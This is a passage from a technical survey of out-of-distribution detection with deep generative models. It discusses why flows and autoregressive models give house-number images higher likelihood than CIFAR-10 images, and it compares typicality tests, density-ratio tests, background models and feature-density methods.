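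Two obstacles make this hard to use. First, no program can compute $K$. We can search for shorter descriptions, but there is no general way to prove that we have found the shortest. If a compressor beats the model's own code length, that is therefore evidence that the input is foreign, but if it doesn't, the input may still be foreign. Second, $K$ depends on the programming language, and can differ between two languages by up to the length of a program that translates one into the other. This hardly matters for very long inputs. For 100 coin tosses, though, the translator could easily be longer than the 81 bits in question, and even a small colour image has only 24,576 bits. At these sizes, choosing a language again means choosing which regularities count.

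Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2019) propose a related, practical test in *Data discovery and anomaly detection using atypicality for real-valued data*. They call a sequence atypical if some alternative model describes it in fewer bits than the model of normal data does, including the bits needed to specify the alternative. Suppose the coin above gives 90 heads in 100 tosses. A code designed for that coin needs 57.4 bits to describe the sequence. A code for a coin with a 90% chance of heads needs 46.9, plus about 3.3 to state that percentage accurately enough, for a total of 50.2. This is about 7 bits fewer, so the sequence is atypical.

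Whether a sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails passes depends on which alternatives the test allows. If they are all coins with a fixed bias, none fits the sequence better than the original coin, so it passes. If they include coins whose next toss depends on the last one, about 14 bits are enough to encode the sequence, and it fails by a wide margin.

The list of alternatives is harder to draw up for photographs. Wang and colleagues object that the method has to learn the alternative model from the test input itself. Learning it this way is reasonable for a long recording whose statistics stay the same throughout, but not for a single photograph, and it is even harder when the alternatives are as flexible as deep generative models.

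## Whether the criterion or the model is at fault

The tests described so far work around the high densities that image models assign to some out-of-distribution images, but do not explain them. House numbers may really have high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10. In that case, even a perfect model would rank them as badly as Glow did, and the threshold rule is at fault. Alternatively, the true distribution may give house numbers no probability at all, in which case the models' density estimates are wrong.

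Zhang and colleagues blame the models. The opposing view, which they call the typical set hypothesis, is that the OOD inputs people care about can lie where the data distribution has high density but little total probability, so a detector should take the typical set into account. This would explain why house numbers don't appear in CIFAR-10 despite their high density, just as draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian never land at the origin.

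Zhang and colleagues attribute the hypothesis to most researchers who had proposed typicality tests, though some stated it less firmly. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote in 2019 about the model's typical set, and later authors applied the argument to the data. Wang and colleagues offer typicality only as a possible explanation, and argue that the failures of 2018 are not clear evidence of a bad model.

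### Overlapping supports

An SVHN image of a house number can have high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution only if it lies in that distribution's support, the set of points where it places probability. The hypothesis therefore implies that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can then separate the two sources perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the in-distribution. For stored images, this is because both sources can produce the same image, so either classification of it will sometimes be wrong. Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect foreign inputs better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues find both consequences implausible for datasets as different as these.

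If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution supports are disjoint, the true density is zero for every out-of-distribution image and positive for every in-distribution one. Thresholding the true density would then give an AUROC of 1.

The impossibility of perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unavoidable error can be tiny. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 10 apart overlap everywhere, but a threshold halfway between them misclassifies only about 3 draws in 10 million. If CIFAR-10's source produced house numbers extremely rarely, the unavoidable error would be too small for anyone to notice. (For continuous data, the proof also needs both sources to have densities over the same space. The source $R$ that Zhang and colleagues built on a diagonal line lies entirely within the support of their two-dimensional Gaussian, yet a test for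 equal coordinates separates the two without error.)

### How small an error is enough

If the true probability of a house number is zero, it seems odd that a well-trained model could be so wrong about it. Zhang and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose the data distribution is spread evenly over a million genuine points, so each has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and a foreign source can produce 10,000 other points. A model takes a share $\eta$ of the probability away from the genuine points and spreads it evenly over the foreign ones. Writing $|P|$ and $|Q|$ for the two numbers of points, each foreign point becomes likelier than each genuine one if

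$$\frac{\eta}{|Q|} > \frac{1-\eta}{|P|}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \eta > \frac{|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}$$

Here the break-even share is 0.99%. If the model moves exactly 1% of its probability to the foreign points, each foreign point gets a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each genuine point keeps $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The average negative log probability of genuine data rises by 0.01 nats, from 13.816 to 13.826. With 1,000 foreign points, the model needs to move only 0.1%, which raises the average by 0.001 nats.

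In this example the foreign points are only 1% more likely than the genuine ones, and anyone who drew a few hundred samples would probably see some. Glow gave house numbers a log density about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images, yet nobody saw it generate one. The example extends to Glow if house numbers occupy a small enough volume. Suppose that, given the rest of the image, each of the 3,072 colour values has slightly under half as many plausible levels in a house number as in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The volumes then differ by a factor of about $e^{2290}$. A model that moved one billionth of its probability to house numbers would still give each of them a log density about 2,270 nats higher than a photograph's. It would generate one house number per billion images, and its average log likelihood on CIFAR-10 would fall by a billionth of a nat.

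Zhang and colleagues think such a difference in volume is plausible, because far more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface. In the extreme case of single-coloured images, the first pixel determines all the others. They concede that the volumes are hard to measure for real datasets.

Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent this kind of error. The loss is infinite if the model gives a training image zero probability, but it barely increases if the model assigns a little probability elsewhere. With finite data, the method therefore favours distributions that are too spread out.

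Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the example relies on the same trade-off between density and volume as the argument for typicality. Both sides can agree that the model gives house numbers high density and almost no total probability. They disagree about whether the data distribution does too.

### How a two-sided test can correct a known error

In the example of a million points, the threshold rule applied to the model's probabilities has an AUROC of 0, because the model gives every foreign point a higher probability than every genuine one. A two-sided test with a margin of 0.005 nats around the average log-probability of genuine points detects all the foreign points with no false alarms. Still, the foreign points are out-of-distribution because the true distribution never produces them, regardless of their typicality. The threshold rule would also have separated the two groups perfectly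 if it had used the true probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues explain the success of the entropy-based test on images in the same way. If new in-distribution images have about the same likelihoods as the training images, images with mistakenly high likelihoods lie farther from the training average, and a test of that distance will detect them. DoSE, applied to the likelihood alone, refines the same idea. On this account, both methods correct for a known bias in the model. That would also explain why the entropy-based test worked better with the average over training images than with the model's own entropy.

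The success of a two-sided test is not evidence that house numbers are dense under the true distribution. Wang and colleagues draw a similar inference from their white-noise test. They conclude that the models are in some sense calibrated and "do know what they don't know", because one can build a working detector from them. But a model can contain enough information to identify an out-of-distribution image and still assign it the wrong density.

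A correction for a known error works only where the model makes that error. When the model correctly gives out-of-distribution images low density, an upper limit on density mostly adds false alarms. This is why the limit made Glow worse at detecting celebrity faces.

### The dispute over support

An identity in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, by Donghwan Kim, Junghun Phee and Hyunsoo Yoon, makes clear what depends on the support. Let $P$ be the data distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $P_\theta$ the model. Then

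$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\|P_\theta) - D(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

$H$ is the entropy, and $D(A\|B)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over draws from $A$ of the log of their density under $A$ divided by their density under $B$. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and infinite if $A$ produces inputs to which $B$ gives no probability. For a perfect model, $D(P\|P_\theta)$ is zero, so foreign inputs have the higher average log density exactly when

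$$H(P) - H(Q) > D(Q\|P)$$

If foreign inputs fall outside the support of $P$, the right-hand side is infinite and a perfect model never reverses the ranking. If they fall inside it, a perfect model can reverse the ranking when the foreign inputs vary much less than the genuine ones.

Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint. They point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images of either dataset makes its density positive everywhere in pixel space. They grant that one could assume the supports are disjoint, and that an input outside the support would arguably be an anomaly. But they advise scepticism, because the Gaussian annulus theorem already shows that our geometric intuitions about density are unreliable. Their own proofs assume positive density everywhere, on the grounds that deep density models in practice spread probability over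 the whole input space.

Noise makes the supports overlap, but it does not by itself give house numbers high density. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one level out of 256, and the closest photograph that CIFAR-10's source can produce differs from a given house number by 10 levels in every colour value. The log density at the house number is then lower than at that photograph by 50 nats per value, or about 154,000 nats in total. For the ranking to reverse, the divergence would have to be smaller than the difference in entropy. That difference is at most about 7,400 nats for stored images, because Glow's average code length for a CIFAR-10 test image was no longer than that. So the typical set hypothesis can hold only if house numbers enter the data distribution in some way other than through noise.

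Zhang and colleagues answer Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by a positive number, so a density of zero stays zero. The change can therefore reorder points within the support, but points outside it still rank below those inside.

Strictly, this reply no longer applies once noise has made the density positive everywhere. In practice, though, only a map that distorts volumes enormously could reverse a gap of 150,000 nats. Converting stored pixel values to light intensity, for example, changes the relative log density of two images by only about 2,600 nats when one is half as bright as the other. More seriously, the reply applies only to the true density. A flow gives every image positive density, so its ranking of images still depends on the coordinates.

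### What the images cannot settle

Zhang and colleagues argue that one would not expect to find a house number even among infinitely many samples from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, but they call this assumption "untestable". CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images. If none of them is a house number, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that house numbers make up less than about one in 20,000 of the images its source produces.

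The two explanations differ over far smaller probabilities. If house numbers occupy a volume smaller than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs by a factor of $e^{2290}$, a total probability of only about $10^{-995}$ is enough to give them the same density. If the people who sorted the photographs would have let a house number through by mistake once in a billion images, house numbers would have a far higher density under the true distribution than photographs of frogs, as the typical set hypothesis requires. But if the true distribution contains only the ten intended classes by definition, house numbers have zero probability. So the dispute is partly about whether "the data distribution" means the process that collected the images, including its mistakes, or the categories its designers had in mind.

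Wang and colleagues tested density models on data whose true density they knew, at least approximately. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and drew 80,000 images from it to train two other models, PixelCNN++ (a later version of PixelCNN) and an energy-based model, which learns the density only up to an unknown constant. Energy-based models were interesting because some trained on real photographs had given the usual foreign datasets lower likelihoods, the opposite of what flows did.

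Wang and colleagues made out-of-distribution images by setting half of each latent code in the VAE to zero. These images had higher density under the true distribution than ordinary images, as the typicality argument predicts. Both trained models also tended to give them higher likelihoods, but the energy-based model separated them from ordinary images much less clearly than the VAE did. So the energy-based model had estimated their density badly, although a correct estimate would also have been high.

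Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's design can influence its density in such regions more than the data do, because image datasets are small relative to the number of dimensions. They suspect that VAEs and autoregressive models make similar mistakes, but could not run the experiment in reverse, because there is no reliable way to draw samples from an energy-based model. The density a model assigns to house numbers, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of their true density.

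### What the models learn instead

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, examines how the flows of that period arrived at these densities. A flow that reached the highest possible training likelihood would put all its density on the training images and be useless for new ones. Any model that generalises has to put some probability on other images, and infinitely many ways of doing so give the same training likelihood. The architecture and the training procedure (together, the model's inductive biases) determine which of these the model learns.

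A typical flow layer transforms each value $x$ in the half it changes into

$$y = (x + t)\,e^{s}$$

where a network computes the shift $t$ and the log scale $s$ from the other half. A large $s$ raises the log determinant and with it the likelihood. But a large $s$ also makes $y$ large, which lowers its density under the Gaussian, unless $-t$ is already close to $x$. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict the hidden values from the visible ones. Each time the typical prediction error halves, $s$ can rise by $\ln 2$, which is worth one bit. In a simplified flow that predicts every value once, errors on house numbers slightly under half the size of those on CIFAR-10 would produce the whole gap of 1.075 bits per dimension.

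The usual layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so a network can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothing, and that its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour. They then replaced the checkerboard with a mask that hides the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but the second and third reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. Because a network trained only on clothing cannot infer one half of a digit from the other, they concluded that the first layer had encoded information about the visible half into the hidden half, which the next layer then decoded.

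A flow can thus raise the likelihood of structured images in general without learning what they depict. Detection improved when Kirichenko and colleagues limited the capacity of the networks inside the layers, and when they trained flows on high-level features instead of pixels. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features* (2020), Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers in Glow, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. This improved detection on the dataset pairs where Glow had failed, but worsened the likelihoods. They also concluded that good detection from raw likelihoods needs an additional training loss that lowers the likelihood of images with foreign high-level features.

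Zhang and colleagues tested whether training a model to assign lower likelihood to out-of-distribution inputs has to worsen its fit to the training data. They trained PixelCNN++ on images of clothing with the standard objective and with one that also lowered the likelihood of digits, using five random seeds for each.

| Training | Average log likelihood of new clothing images | AUROC for digits |
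|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1,550 ± 6 | 0.097 |
| Maximum likelihood, with digits pushed down | −1,562 ± 7 | 1.000 |

The second model's log-likelihood on clothing was lower by about 12 nats per image, or 0.02 bits per dimension. The same architecture can therefore represent two distributions that fit clothing almost equally well but assign very different densities to digits. This is good evidence that ordinary training does not determine the density of digits. It doesn't show which density is correct, because the second model gave digits low density only after Zhang and colleagues trained it to.

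The reversal also occurs without deep networks. Wang and colleagues fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. Using its density to detect SVHN gave an AUROC of 0.02, while a two-sided test on the same density gave 0.76. They took this as a reason to doubt that the failures come from a defect particular to deep generative models. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so we would also expect it to fail if estimation error were to blame.

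These flows and autoregressive models are long outdated, but a much better image generator has similar trouble. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, trained on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photographs. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which measures how well the model removes noise from an image and approximates a bound on the image's log likelihood. The model detected iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, fairly well, but failed "catastrophically" on Describable Textures, a set of close-up patterns. When they added noise to textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, though it had never trained on that dataset.

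This result is hard to explain if the score reflects what an image depicts. ImageNet contains many photographs of animals, so one would expect iNaturalist to score as more familiar than a close-up of stripes. The result makes more sense if the model has learned to restore surfaces and edges of all kinds. As with flows, though, the experiment shows how the model assigns its scores but does not establish the true density of textures.

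### Why tabular data rarely show the reversal

If the reversal were a general defect of density as a criterion, it should also appear outside images. Kim and colleagues looked for it in 47 tabular datasets, where they compared the likelihood of a simple flow called NICE with 13 other anomaly detectors. The flow's likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, against 0.836 for the runner-up. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where 8 of the 13 other detectors also fell below 0.5.

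Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC alone is not counterintuitive, since the anomalies may be hard to detect. They count a failure as counterintuitive only if most other detectors beat the likelihood test by a wide margin, and none of the 47 datasets met that standard. Their main criterion is lenient because it uses the smallest of the winning margins, so one detector that barely wins is enough to keep a failure from counting. The result doesn't depend on this leniency, however, because the largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any dataset was 0.166, and the smallest margin they required in their main analysis was 0.3.

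They suggest two reasons for the difference from images. The first is dimension. Most of the tabular datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a small colour image. If each dimension contributes equally to the difference in average log density, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained flows on those. The table gives the AUROC of the threshold rule.

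| Trained on | OOD images | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

High dimension amplifies the reversal, but the reversal has some other cause. Using fewer dimensions made it milder but did not remove it. With 30 components, a number of dimensions common for tabular data, all three AUROC values for SVHN are still below 0.5. The same pattern appears in a simple calculation where genuine data follow a standard Gaussian and foreign data follow one with the same centre and half the standard deviation. The AUROC of the true density is already 0.30 in one dimension and falls to 0.02 in ten.

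Kim and colleagues' other reason is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer local regularities to exploit. They measured this by intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers it takes to describe the data locally. For CIFAR-10 it was 11, or 0.4% of the number of values in an image. In four example tables it was between 39% and 81% of the number of columns. They add that 82% of the tables on which the flow ranked third or lower had an intrinsic dimension below half the number of columns. That figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the tables on which the flow ranked first or second.

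The identity for the difference in log densities suggests another possible reason, separate from dimension and correlation. A well-fitted model can give foreign inputs higher log densities on average only if they have lower entropy than the genuine ones. House numbers probably vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. If fraudulent payments or faulty machine readings vary at least as much as normal ones, an accurate density model will on average give them lower log densities, regardless of how many columns the table has.

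## Comparing against an explicit alternative distribution

How well a density threshold works depends on the out-of-distribution inputs it is used to detect. One can therefore model the out-of-distribution inputs one expects with a second distribution, and test whether an input is more likely to have come from that distribution or from the training distribution.

### The ratio of two densities

Let $p$ be the density of in-distribution inputs, $q$ the density of OOD inputs, and $\alpha$ the share of all inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule gives

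$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\,q(x)}{\alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{1}{r(x)}}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The probability that an input is OOD depends on the input only through the density ratio $r(x)$, and it increases with that ratio. The share $\alpha$ affects where to put the threshold but not how inputs rank.

The two populations have mean heights of 175 and 162 cm, each with a standard deviation of 7 cm. At 160 cm, the second population's density is about 9.5 times the first's. If half of all inputs come from the second population, someone of that height has a 91% probability of belonging to it. If only 1% do, the probability is 9%.

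Thresholding the ratio also gives the best possible test, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Flagging a region adds false alarms in proportion to its probability under $p$ and detections in proportion to its probability under $q$. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test therefore flags the inputs where $q/p$ is highest. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC. For the heights, the ratio falls steadily as height rises, so the best test flags only short people. Its AUROC is 0.905, compared with 0.83 for the density threshold.

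A change of coordinates divides both densities at a point by the same Jacobian factor $J(x)$, which cancels:

$$\frac{q_Y(f(x))}{p_Y(f(x))} = \frac{q_X(x)/J(x)}{p_X(x)/J(x)} = \frac{q_X(x)}{p_X(x)}$$

Suppose the factory whose square plates have sides spread evenly from 1 to 3 cm receives some plates from a competitor, and the areas of the competitor's plates are spread evenly from 1 to 9 square centimetres. For a plate with 3 cm sides, the density per centimetre of side length is 0.75 for the competitor and 0.5 for the factory. Per square centimetre of area, the densities are 0.125 and 0.083. The ratio of the competitor's density to the factory's is 1.5 in both cases.

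This invariance applies to a fixed pair of distributions. Retraining both models on the same photographs in a different colour space produces two new estimates, and their ratio may well change.

### The alternative behind the threshold rule

If $q$ is constant, the ratio is that constant divided by $p(x)$, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low density. Bishop (1994) justified his rule this way. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reject the common description of ratio tests as patches for a broken method. They argue that the ratio is the principled test and that the density threshold is the special case where the alternative is constant.

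Järve and colleagues prove that the density threshold has the best possible AUROC under that assumption. Their argument also applies to some non-uniform $q$. The density threshold gives the same ranking as $q/p$ if and only if $q$ is constant on each level set of $p$ and $q/p$ falls as $p$ rises. For example, if foreign heights come in equal parts from populations averaging 162 and 188 cm, $q/p$ depends only on the distance from 175 cm and grows with it, so the density threshold is again the best test.

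The entropy-based test also has an implicit alternative, so moving from density to typicality replaces one unstated assumption about foreign inputs with another. For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, this test is the best possible one on single inputs if foreign inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians with the same centre. In this mixture, 47% of inputs come from a Gaussian with a variance about 5% smaller than the standard Gaussian's, and 53% from one with a variance about 5% larger.

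A uniform distribution over pixel values is a poor alternative for images because almost every draw from it looks like static, which the density threshold already detects perfectly. It assigns every 8-bit image 8 bits per dimension, while Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers 2.389. If static is the only alternative, Bayes' rule therefore favors classifying a typical house number as CIFAR-10 by about 17,000 bits. This is the correct choice between the two, since a house number resembles a photograph far more than it resembles static.

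Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. For example, inputs spread evenly over stored pixel values are not spread evenly over light intensity. Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find coordinates in which the OOD inputs are uniform. Applying Le Lan and Dinh's method for flattening $p$ to $q$ instead would settle much of this conjecture, provided $q$ is positive throughout a convex space. The in-distribution density in the resulting coordinates equals $p/q$, so the threshold rule becomes the ratio test, but constructing those coordinates requires knowing $q$.

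### Wrong models that detect better

Since the best score is a ratio, an accurate model of $p$ need not be the best model to threshold. Zhang and colleagues make the point with a deliberately wrong model,

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $C$ makes the total probability 1. Thresholding this model's density is the ratio test, so it does at least as well as thresholding the true density, and usually better.

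Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the training data, the OOD data and the model all have normal distributions with variance 1. Their means are 0, 2 and an adjustable $\mu$, respectively. The ratio $q/p$ of OOD density to training density is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best test flags large values of $x$. The model's density ranks inputs by their distance from $\mu$, and this ranking approaches the ranking by $x$ as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity. Compared with $\mu = 0$, the model's average log likelihood on the training data is lower by $\mu^2/2$ nats, which grows without limit.

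| Model mean $\mu$ | Loss in average log likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 nats | 0.500 |
| 0 (the true mean) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 nats | 0.919 |
| −2 | 2 nats | 0.921 |

The models with means of 1 and −1 fit the training data equally badly, but the first is useless as a detector while the second outperforms the true density. A user cannot tell from the training data which kind of error their model has. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead of 2, the model in the last row would have an AUROC of 0.145.

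Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in a real network. To have a true density to compare with, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the data distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and trained another Glow on those images for only 50 epochs. The new model was clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension on fresh draws versus 3.45 for the true density. But it detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density. The undertrained model gave all images lower likelihoods than the true density did, and the difference was largest for faces.

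Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that out-of-distribution images lie inside the support of the data distribution, but two overlapping normal distributions show the same effect.

The same reasoning explains the finding by Li and colleagues that detection can get worse as likelihood improves. Fitting a model to the training data does not involve the out-of-distribution images, so a better fit does not necessarily make them easier to detect.

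### Background models, compressors and general images

The true $q$ is unknown, so practical methods use a stand-in. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a medical problem. It cites estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier that identifies bacteria from their DNA will encounter many species it has never seen. The likelihood of a sequence model detected new species with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the proportion of G and C bases in a sequence, which differs between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a species is new.

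The remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently. It trains one model on the real data and another, with the same architecture, on copies in which roughly 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values, chosen at random, are replaced. The changes destroy the meaningful patterns but leave the overall statistics largely intact. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods.

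Suppose both models assign each background pixel a negative log-likelihood of 0.1 nats. For each remaining pixel, the model of clothing assigns 3 nats in a shirt and 5 in a digit, while the background model assigns 4 in either.

| Image | Log likelihood, clothing model | Log likelihood, background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt, 400 background pixels of 784 | −1,192 | −1,576 | +384 |
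| Digit, 650 background pixels of 784 | −735 | −601 | −134 |

The digit has the higher likelihood because most of it is background, but the difference ranks it as more suspicious. With PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.091 to 0.996. Ren and colleagues did use other foreign data to choose the rate of changes, such as NotMNIST letters for the test on digits, though they report that simulated foreign data can serve instead.

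Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, needed no second network. They noticed that likelihood follows the simplicity of an image. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood under Glow rose steadily. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. So they subtracted the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's code length:

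$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A lossless compressor implies a distribution in which an image $x$ has probability $2^{-L(x)}$, so $S$ is the logarithm of a density ratio. $S$ is also a computable stand-in for the randomness deficiency that replaces the shortest program with an ordinary compressor. The table gives AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
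|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The value in the last row should be 0.5. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the training images, so some of Glow's apparent success, for instance on CIFAR-100, probably comes from distinguishing images it was trained on from unseen ones. This effect cannot explain the improvement on house numbers.

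Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues used a model of images in general as the alternative, trained on a huge collection of small web pictures. Such a collection may contain images like the in-distribution ones, which does no harm in principle. If a share $w$ of the alternative is $p$ itself and the rest is $q'$, then

$$\frac{q}{p} = w + (1-w)\,\frac{q'}{p}$$

and the ranking is the same as for $q'$ alone.

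These stand-ins can also compensate for errors in the density model. If a network wrongly gives smooth images high density, a second network of the same design, or a compressor, will probably score them highly too, and the shared error cancels. So their success, like that of the two-sided test, doesn't show whether house numbers have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution.

Zhang and Wischik write several more methods as ratios of this form, including one that flags an input when a classifier is unsure of its label. If $h(x)$ is the label entropy, the implied alternative is proportional to $e^{h(x)}p(x)$. Practically any score could replace $h$ here, so the fact that a method can be written as a ratio is evidence for it only if the implied alternative resembles the inputs the method will be used on. Zhang and Wischik know of no work on what the alternative implied by label entropy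 looks like.

### Density over learned features

Another remedy keeps the density threshold but applies it to a network's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on activations from the layer before the output in ResNet-18 image classifiers. A diffusion model can map a feature vector to Gaussian noise along a smooth path, and tracking the change in volume along that path gives the log density.

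They tested two scores, the full log density and the log density of the noise alone, which depends only on the noise vector's norm. They compared these with six strong detectors that use the same classifiers. One of the six, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is a kind of ratio test that compares how well an input fits the nearest class with how well it fits a single Gaussian for all the training data. "Near" foreign images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do.

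| Trained on | Foreign images | Feature density | Noise density | Relative Mahalanobis | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.826 | 0.837 |
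| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.939 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the reversal disappeared, and feature density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. On ImageNet, it was little better than guessing for near out-of-distribution images, so the claim by Järve and colleagues that it matches the leading methods holds for CIFAR-10 at most. They suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or poorly tuned. A single Gaussian with independent coordinates did better on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.772, but much worse than the diffusion model on the CIFAR sets.

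The relative Mahalanobis distance outperformed feature density in all six rows. The two methods also model the features differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of using a ratio instead of a density. Li and colleagues found that for vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the relative version improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

Choosing the features still involves a guess about foreign inputs, and here the classifier's labels determine that guess. The density still depends on the coordinates used for the features, unless one divides it by another density over the same features.

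### When the guess is wrong

A ratio test built for the wrong alternative can perform worse than a test with no explicit alternative. At a 5% false positive rate, the best test for detecting the population averaging 162 cm flags people shorter than 163.5 cm. If the foreign inputs instead come from a population averaging 188 cm, this test catches about 1 in 4,000 of them, while the density threshold catches 46%.

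For background models, *Resultant* (2024) works out when the ratio widens the gap in average score between the two sources. With $p_b$ as the background model, the change in the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_b(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_b(x)]$$

This is positive only if the background model gives foreign inputs a higher likelihood on average. The ratio widens the gap where the reversal occurs and narrows it where likelihood alone already detected foreign inputs, which fits the drop on TinyImageNet with PixelCNN++. The AUROC can still rise when the gap narrows, as it did for celebrity faces, because subtracting the compressed size also removes much of the variation among images from the same source.

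Li and colleagues tested what happens when the guessed alternative distribution is wrong. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "foreign" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had been trained to accept. The researchers consider it unrealistic to collect representative foreign examples in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar input is different each time.

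A broad alternative is safer than a narrow one and can weaken detection only slightly. Suppose $q$ is an equal mixture of 1,000 possible sources. If an input comes from one of them, the mixture's density is at least a thousandth of that source's density, so the log ratio is at most about 6.9 nats lower than if $q$ were that source alone. Differences between image sources are often hundreds or thousands of nats. For any $q$, the average of $q/p$ over draws from $p$ is at most 1, so a threshold of 1,000 on the ratio falsely flags at most one in-distribution input in 1,000.

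That guarantee requires the true $p$. With a learned model, the user still has to set the threshold on held-out data. A mixture protects only against inputs from the sources it includes, since the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues also applies to ratios.

The alternative distribution also has to leave out differences that don't matter to the user. If it contains cartoons, a detector for a cat-and-dog classifier will flag cartoon cats that the classifier might have labelled correctly. Training the classifier itself on outside examples can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a large set of other images. It became better at detecting most unfamiliar classes, except handwritten digits, but its accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.
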